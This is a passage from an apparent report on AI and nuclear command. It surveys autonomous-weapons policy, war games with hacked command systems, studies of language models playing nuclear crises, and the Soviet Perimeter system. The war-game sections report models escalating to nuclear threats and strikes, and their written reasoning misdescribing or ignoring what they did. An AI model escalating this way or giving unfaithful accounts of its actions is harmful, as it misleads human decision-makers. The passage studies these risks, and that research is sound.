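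Hegseth's command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the memo calls for a path to establishing it by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command but must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. The Pentagon's earlier Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered only hundreds.

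American policy would allow US Special Operations Command to use weapons that select their own targets. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive in 2023 stresses that it does not require a person in the loop. The directive does require senior officials to review some types of these weapons before formal development and again before use. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of the command, said he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend" (AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026)).

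Russia has set up a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. A draft government strategy, which also covers civilian aircraft, aims for about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. CSIS finds that Russia has had more success with cheap designs from volunteer workshops than with ambitious state projects. Russia still depends heavily on foreign electronics. CSIS identified AI-related parts in Russian drones, and American companies made 57 percent of the processors among them. These are mostly ordinary commercial products, which are hard to keep out of a war.

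For years, China has promoted "intelligentised" warfare, its term for war shaped by AI. A state company tested a truck that launches swarms of small drones in 2020, and the military displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. These displays show what China can build, but not how much its weapons can do without an operator. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no recovered wreckage to examine for evidence of this.

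## War games with hacked command systems and AI advisers

Researchers know of no crisis in which someone hacked a nuclear command system or great powers fought with large autonomous forces, so they run war games, in which players decide how to respond to an invented crisis. Some researchers now give the same task to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Human players have seldom used nuclear weapons. Language models have chosen to use them in under 2 percent of answers in some tests and in almost every game in others, and much of that difference probably comes from how researchers set up the tests.

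### Teams that could switch off an enemy's missiles

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game played by 580 people in 115 teams, at venues including universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which is disputing a border region with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising and claims the region. In the second, it invades and readies its nuclear forces.

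The researchers varied only whether a team had a hack that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had the same kind of hack against that team.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A hack, and no weakness of its own | 41% | 21% |
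| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, so these games did not support the common fear that a government that discovers a vulnerability in its NC3 will launch while it still can. Every team that used nuclear weapons could hack the enemy. The percentages imply that there were about nine of these teams. If the ability to hack had made no difference, each would have had a roughly even chance of having it, and the chance that all nine had it would be (½)⁹, or about 1 in 500.

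The hack made teams bolder because it seemed to prevent the enemy from retaliating for a time. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces relied on hacking, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. The briefing described the hack and the weakness in nearly the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust their own hack more than they feared the enemy's. Over 30 percent of the teams without a hack still included one in their second plan.

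Teams with only a weakness became more cautious. In the first scenario, about 60 percent of their players said the weakness had held them back from using nuclear weapons, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some teams with a weakness tried to get around it by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One ordered local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war.

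Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one would probably be. The teams also had no live opponent, so an overconfident team never found out that its hack had failed. About 16 percent of the players had nuclear expertise, and some were students. Because the researchers assigned the hacks at random, these limits matter more for the exact percentages than for the contrast between teams.

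### Autonomous forces on both sides

In a game that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asian conflict, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, gives the sequence of events:

1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
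2. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
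6. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of events suggests two further causes: the Americans could not interpret an order that a machine had produced, and China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without killing anyone, which made each attack seem minor. Players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's games showed more restraint over lost drones, but in RAND's game the losses of machines added up until one side responded by killing people.

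RAND thought escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed at the front. The American and Japanese forces were closer to the first arrangement and the Chinese forces to the second. This was a single game, and other players might have produced a different outcome. The sides also differed in ways other than their use of AI, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome which difference mattered.

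### People and language models in the same crisis

Early research found that language models tended to escalate in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), five models played the leaders of invented nations, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," Jacquelyn Schneider said of such experiments, according to The Decoder, referring to an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and a game without human players cannot show whether people would have done better.

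Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 people with national security backgrounds, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. Players advised an American president on a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese crews. The players then had to plan a response.

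| Player | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as people chose them |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 |

All three models were more likely than the people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Adding the three priorities from the president's briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though the last priority was to avoid escalating the crisis.

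Each model wrote a whole team's discussion, and the researchers found these discussions full of "farcical harmony". Making the imaginary players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Human teams in the hacking game argued much more. One player who had pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". If objections from colleagues help keep people from using nuclear weapons, a model that imitates a committee may lack that check.

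A separate concern is that learning whether the AI weapon was accurate had no significant effect on what the human teams recommended. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. The game had no nuclear options, so this comparison between people and machines provides no direct evidence about nuclear use.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

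On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number that the models could not see:

| Level | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of surrender, withdrawal or concession |
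| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional fighting |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to attack cities, and final preparations |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear attack |

Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

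In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached level 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That count may be slightly high, because levels 850 and 950 are threats and preparations, not strikes. In 16 games, a model threatened all-out nuclear war or went further. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 percent figure to nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives the same figure both for games in which the sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

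There were three all-out attacks, but a model deliberately chose only one of them:

| Model | Reached level 450, out of 14 appearances | Reached level 850 | All-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1, deliberate |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both after accidents |

(A game between two copies of a model counts as two appearances.)

In its two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. The models never used any of the eight options for concession, withdrawal or surrender, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took, returning to the positions held before the crisis, made up about 7 percent of all actions. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

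GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached level 450 in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. If deadlines had no effect, the chance that all four open-ended games would be among its six losses is about 3 percent:

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.03

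The deadline games also used different scenarios, some of which put the state's survival at risk, so the deadline may not have been the cause. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a tester who had used only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 far more restrained than it proved to be.

All three models are much less capable than the strongest public models of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newer models' greater ability is not evidence that they would be more or less willing to escalate. Payne expected that newer models might behave differently and wants to track how behavior changes from one generation to the next.

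### How much came from the rules

The rules rewarded escalation, which is a bigger problem than the small sample of 21 games. On each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A model that made concessions while its rival kept fighting lost territory every turn. If both sides launched an all-out attack together, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that launched alone could win. The models were not shown the numbers behind the options, but they were shown how the territory changed.

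Some briefings also pushed the models towards using nuclear weapons. One said that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that with the nation's survival at stake, all options must be considered. One of the two leaders was a dramatic gambler with a high tolerance for risk, so a model in that role was partly following its instructions.

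Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style, and that three models given identical briefings each behaved differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under rules that did not reward escalation.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game with different rules. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and at first they set their own aims. They avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear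 weapons were used.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter. They suspect that models escalate because a game gives them something to win. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to the training data, which they say contains much more about threats and deterrence than about de-escalation. The explanations are compatible, since a model given a goal may use the strategies most common in its training data. League and Dawson propose testing the explanations by running one model through one crisis a few hundred times, with and without a set goal and with and without a menu.

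Results from other simulations also differ from Payne's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and came when a side was about to lose a conventional war. These games most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Each of Payne's games had a winner, partly because the rules awarded victory to whichever side was ahead at the end.

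Another objection is that the models' explanations may not show why they acted. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, in which GPT-5.2, for instance, described the strikes that the accident rule turned into all-out war as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing, which makes it less likely that they invented a justification afterwards. But sometimes a model described a danger accurately and then acted as if it were not there. League and Dawson found a different problem in games about the Napoleonic Wars, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever was happening in the game. The AI player was apparently repeating history instead of responding to its situation.

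### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) avoids some of these problems by asking single questions. It uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

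The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9 percent. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures look very different from Payne's 20 games out of 21, but part of the gap is a matter of counting. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

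1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

Long games therefore explain some of the difference, and the scoring and briefings probably explain much of the rest. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent either, since each depends on what the other side has just done.

The benchmark also measured how consistent the advice was. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. This inconsistency would make it easy to find support for a decision already made. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an aide who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

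The models' choices depended more on which state they were advising than on added sentences about threats to its survival and possible nuclear strikes. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States, while the added sentences changed no model's rate by more than about eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between states a bias, because some states plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Language may also matter, as they cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

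The fixed menu is also a weakness here. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a rate of 8 or 23 percent is higher than the rate a panel of experts would produce.

### Advice without launch authority

Payne (2026) argues in *Shall we play a game?* that models are starting to support human strategists and that armed forces will soon use them in combat decisions well below the nuclear level. This is his reply to the objection that "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT". Jensen and colleagues make a similar argument that language models may influence the assessments and options that reach the people who make nuclear decisions, though they do not want models to make those decisions.

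This is a good reason to study the models' tendencies, particularly since militaries already use language models for planning and analysis. How much those tendencies would affect a decision depends on how far people follow the advice. These experiments did not test that, because they put either people or models in charge, not people advised by a model. The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a computer's false report within a minute, but they were identifying an object on a screen. A president's advisers might be more sceptical about a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or they might welcome one that seemed to come from a neutral source.

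Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that governments should not base plans or crisis decisions on games that use language models unless someone has made an auditable case that this is safe. Matlin is particularly concerned about games in which a model is also the umpire, because the model's wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens next. Payne's game avoided this by using fixed formulas. Matlin would still use open-ended games to look for failures in models that might influence decisions. Payne's results are more useful for that purpose than as a forecast, since even an artificial game can reveal that a restrained model may abandon restraint when it faces defeat.

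### Warnings that players could not check

Most of these games provide little evidence about hacked early-warning systems. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, the hack stopped missiles from being launched but did not create a false picture of an attack, so the results apply to a government that knows its NC3 may not work. The immediate reaction was caution, which is encouraging, but some teams took worrying precautions. The experiment does not show what the same players would have done if their screens had shown incoming missiles and they had ten minutes to decide. RAND's game and the one by Lamparth and colleagues concern autonomous weapons, and none of the benchmark's main scores measures a response to a false warning.

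Payne's accident rule is somewhat closer to a forged warning. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the other side had to react to an escalation that nobody had intended. But that escalation was real, whereas a forged warning shows an attack that does not exist.

In the scenario that matches most closely, a briefing about striking first told a model that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours. In one game, Gemini responded by deliberately launching an all-out attack by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 chose to prepare a strike and issue a final warning, which the accident rule turned into an attack. In another game, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and reduced its use of force.

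Even this scenario left out the checks that stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The models had no second sensor and nobody to telephone, and they had already read in the briefing that waiting would be fatal. A better experiment would give the same warning to people, models, and people advised by a model. The warning would be false in some games and real in others, and some players would have radar data to compare with the satellite report. The researchers could then measure how often each group recommended a launch on a false warning, and how much the radar data helped.

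## Automated nuclear retaliation and the pledges of human control

In the hacking war game, some teams with a vulnerable command system gave launch authority to local commanders or to machines. The Soviet Union did something similar in the 1980s when it built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a partly automatic system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Most nuclear-armed states have since promised that humans will control decisions on nuclear use, but these promises differ in scope, and outsiders cannot check whether states keep them.

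### How Perimeter was meant to work

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles fired from submarines or from Western Europe could destroy Moscow before anyone there had ordered a response. Most of what is public about their solution comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, from the American analyst Bruce Blair, who described the system in The New York Times in 1993, and from the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. They describe roughly this sequence:

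1. In a crisis, senior leaders switch the system on. In peacetime it is largely dormant.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground shock, light, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff, the military's central command. If the links work, it assumes that someone is still alive to give orders, and goes no further.
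4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The crew launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. In a test in November 1984, one flew from a range in southern Russia and transmitted a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off. The system went on duty in early 1985. The United States also kept a few missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads until 1991.

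The main dispute is whether Perimeter could launch without the bunker crew. Yarynich insisted it could not, and Hoffman writes that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, likewise call the system semi-autonomous and describe the automatic step as a transfer of authority to a lower-level official. But former Soviet officials and weapons designers contradicted one another in interviews in the early 1990s, and some described sensors that would trigger the command rockets directly. The evidence favours a human crew, but it consists mostly of recollections, and nobody has published the technical documents that would settle the question. A system with a crew could also have an automatic setting that its operators never expected to use.

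Even less is known about Perimeter's current state. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said that Russia had improved it, but worried that an American first strike would leave it few missiles to launch. No public source shows what sensors it now uses or whether any of its software uses machine learning. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

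### The case for a dead hand

Automated retaliation could make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of an attack has a strong reason to launch on warning, because there may be no later chance. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait, because others will retaliate if the attack is real and nothing will happen if no explosions follow. Yarynich thought this was the system's main value, since it gave Soviet leaders a way to resist advisers who wanted to launch at once.

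This account also explains why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which would otherwise make little sense. A secret system could not discourage an American attack, but it could still calm the Soviet leaders who knew about it.

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They wrote that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, would leave a president less and less time between the first warning and the first explosion. They suggested that the country might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They repeated the argument in 2024.

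The American proposal would be more vulnerable to false alarms than Perimeter. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on its own territory, which are much harder to mistake than a dot on a radar screen. A system designed to beat a shortening flight time would have to act on warning data, before anything had exploded. It would therefore automate launch on warning, which Perimeter was supposed to make unnecessary. The test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980 could not have set off a system like Perimeter, but similar errors could mislead the American system.

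Critics replied that the United States' missile submarines already guaranteed retaliation. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and promoted AI for almost every other military purpose, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use it. Lowther and McGiffin have a partial answer to the point about submarines, because a submarine still needs a valid order and the people who can give it might be dead. But governments have ways to deal with this without automation. American law sets out a line of succession, and the United States keeps airborne command posts. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

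These arrangements suit a country whose submarines can survive a first strike. A state with few missiles, all of them on land, and a leadership concentrated in one city has more reason to want a system that retaliates automatically if its leaders are killed. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law requiring its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. It is unclear from the wording whether a machine or a commander with standing orders would launch the missiles.

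### Using automation to threaten

Perimeter was defensive, but a state could also automate a nuclear launch to coerce other states. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite retaliation. Automating the launch makes the threat easier to believe, because the computer would carry it out even if the leader were reluctant.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it intervenes. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read either that people controlled the launch in the normal way or that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors and early-warning systems detected an intervention.

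| | Effect of automating the threat |
|---|---|
| Public: belief that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | More than 13 percentage points higher |
| MPs: support for backing down over Estonia | 9 percentage points higher |
| MPs: belief in the threat | No higher on average |

The result for the public is fairly solid. If about 500 people read each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. The result for the MPs is much weaker because each group had only about 50 people. A simple comparison of percentages then has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a nine-point gap could easily be chance. A more elaborate analysis could narrow that margin, but hardly enough to make the figure precise.

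It is also odd that MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their own estimates because the technology was new and they could not bargain with a computer. That is plausible, but there were so few MPs that the pattern may be due to chance.

Russia would also have to persuade its opponents that the system existed. It would not show them the code, for fear that they would find a weakness, and a government that expected to gain from the claim would have every reason to bluff. But opponents need not be convinced for the threat to have an effect. Suppose that they think there is a 2 percent chance that a human leader would carry it out, a 90 percent chance that a machine would, and a 10 percent chance that the machine is real:

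Chance of a nuclear strike = (0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 2%) ≈ 11 percent

With these invented numbers, the claim raises the danger more than fivefold even though its audience thinks it is 90 percent likely to be a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz don't conclude that NATO should copy the idea. They recommend making nuclear forces harder to destroy, threatening sanctions against states that automate launch decisions, and using war games to rehearse responses to a threat of automated retaliation.

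### What bad inputs would do

An automated threat deters only if the machine correctly detects what has happened. The system in the Estonian scenario has to recognise an intervention, which is less clearly defined than a nuclear explosion. A NATO exercise, a stray drone or a flight of Estonian aircraft might look like one. A false detection would cause the nuclear strike that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary, even though NATO had obeyed. Opponents who understood this would have less reason to obey, since obeying would not fully protect them.

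An outsider who wanted a war could hack the system and feed it false evidence of an intervention or attack. The outsider would have to deceive only the software, because there would be no officers to question strange data. An enemy could instead hack the system to stop it from detecting a real intervention or attack. If the enemy was confident this would work, the threat of automatic retaliation would no longer deter it and might even encourage it to attack, as in the hacking war game.

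Perimeter's requirement for several conditions at once gives it some protection, but war can remove that protection. Suppose that on any day when the system is switched on, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that its sensors falsely report nuclear explosions and a 1 in 1,000 chance that its links to the General Staff fail for unrelated reasons. The chance of both on the same day is:

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million

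If conventional bombing or a cyberattack has already cut the links, only the false report is still needed, and the daily chance rises a thousandfold to 1 in 100,000. In another form of entanglement, an attacker might cut those links for ordinary military reasons without knowing that Perimeter used them.

Correct inputs could also lead to war with a country that had not attacked Russia. If a terrorist bomb or an accident with Russia's own weapons caused a nuclear explosion in Moscow, the sensors would detect a real blast and the links to the General Staff might be cut, but neither condition would show who was responsible.

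The crew is then the last protection, and a weaker one than it sounds. Petrov and the American officers of 1980 could ask others for a second opinion, but Perimeter's crew would receive launch authority because the line to headquarters was dead. They would have to decide whether to launch with very little outside information. That might make them hesitate, or they might equally take the silence as proof that everyone above them had died.

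A modern version of Perimeter could be harder to trust. As far as anyone knows, the original followed fixed rules that engineers could read and test one by one. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that machine learning would be more opaque and that automation bias would add to the danger.

### The promises states have made

In the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, had recommended in January 2021 that the United States publicly state that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who proposed such a sentence at the White House later that year, told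 ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found it "weird" and wondered why anyone would do otherwise. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

Britain made its own promise in June 2022 and joined France and the United States in a similar one in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Both came before the American review was published in October, although Pranay Vaddi, another former official, calls the review's promise a first among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

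China took until 16 November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi says American officials had worked on this for about two years. He counts it as a success because it is rare in this field to get one sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but he adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Neither side accepted limits on a particular system or offered to show the other anything.

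The table combines the Arms Control Association's collection of statements with each state's vote on a December 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command.

| State | Public position on human control | UN vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (restated May 2026) | Against |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | Against |
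| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | Against |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and human responsibility for all relevant weapons | Abstained |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | Abstained |
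| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

American law adds little to the policy. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy carries no penalty. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The Trump administration kept the 2022 promise, but a future president could drop it without anyone's approval.

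### Why nuclear states opposed the UN resolution

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

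The UN General Assembly's nonbinding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

France, Britain and the United States voted against the text, although it took note of their promises and contained a principle they had already endorsed. They objected that it did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to NC3, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Australia voted in favour but had a similar complaint. RSIS reports that China abstained for reasons resembling those of the other nuclear powers, while Pakistan thought the text neglected dangers outside NC3 and differences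 in how nuclear states manage their forces.

Russia's delegate objected that such sensitive matters should be discussed mainly among the states with nuclear weapons. He or she also called the resolution premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control (transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The point about definitions is fair, but it applies equally to Russia's own promise that human judgement plays a decisive role.

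The resolution's scope probably mattered too. States had promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution calls for it across the whole command system, including sensors and communications. A government that plans to put AI into its warning network might accept human control over launch decisions but worry about how others would interpret the wider requirement. The United States also objected to a broader resolution on military AI that autumn, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime", although it had voted for a similar text in 2024.

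The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in October India told the disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 4 December, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

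### What the pledges leave open

Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable listed eight ways in which AI could enter the nuclear enterprise, from research and maintenance to monitoring, planning, advice and, at the extreme, automatic launch. The pledges deal clearly only with the last. This is how three of the texts seem to apply to some harder cases:

| Use of a machine | Biden–Xi statement | US policy | UN resolution |
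|---|---|---|---|
| It decides to launch without any human decision | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A leader switches it on, and it launches later if preset conditions are met | Arguable | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |
| It merges sensor data and reports an attack, and a leader decides | Allowed | Allowed if a person has some part in the process | Allowed with human oversight |
| It recommends a nuclear option, and a leader decides | Allowed | Allowed if a person has some part in the process | Allowed with human oversight |

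Lowther and McGiffin's "predetermined response decisions" would use the loophole in the second row. A president who had approved the rules in advance could claim to have already made the decision, with the machine only carrying it out. The Biden–Xi sentence doesn't rule this out because it doesn't say when the human has to decide. American policy is stricter because it also requires a person to take part in executing the order.

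Perimeter might comply with most of the pledges, since its crew would make the final choice. It is harder to reconcile with Russia's 2026 statement about strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership, because the system is meant for use when that leadership is dead.

McGuire expects that once nuclear war had begun, AI would probably make many decisions, potentially including some on further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines that, perhaps 30 years from now, a president could approve one overall option and autonomous delivery systems would then carry out the individual strikes. The American pledge covers decisions to start and to "terminate" nuclear use, but it is not clear that it would require a person to approve each strike in between.

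The third row of the table matters most for false alarms. A president who launches because of a forged or mistaken warning has still kept every one of these promises. The American wording mentions "informing" the president, which on a strict reading covers missile warning. But the Pentagon wrote its definition of a human in the loop for weapons, and it doesn't cover what a person has to do when software produces an assessment. An officer who reads a fused warning aloud to the president is in some sense in the loop, even if the officer could not have found an error in it.

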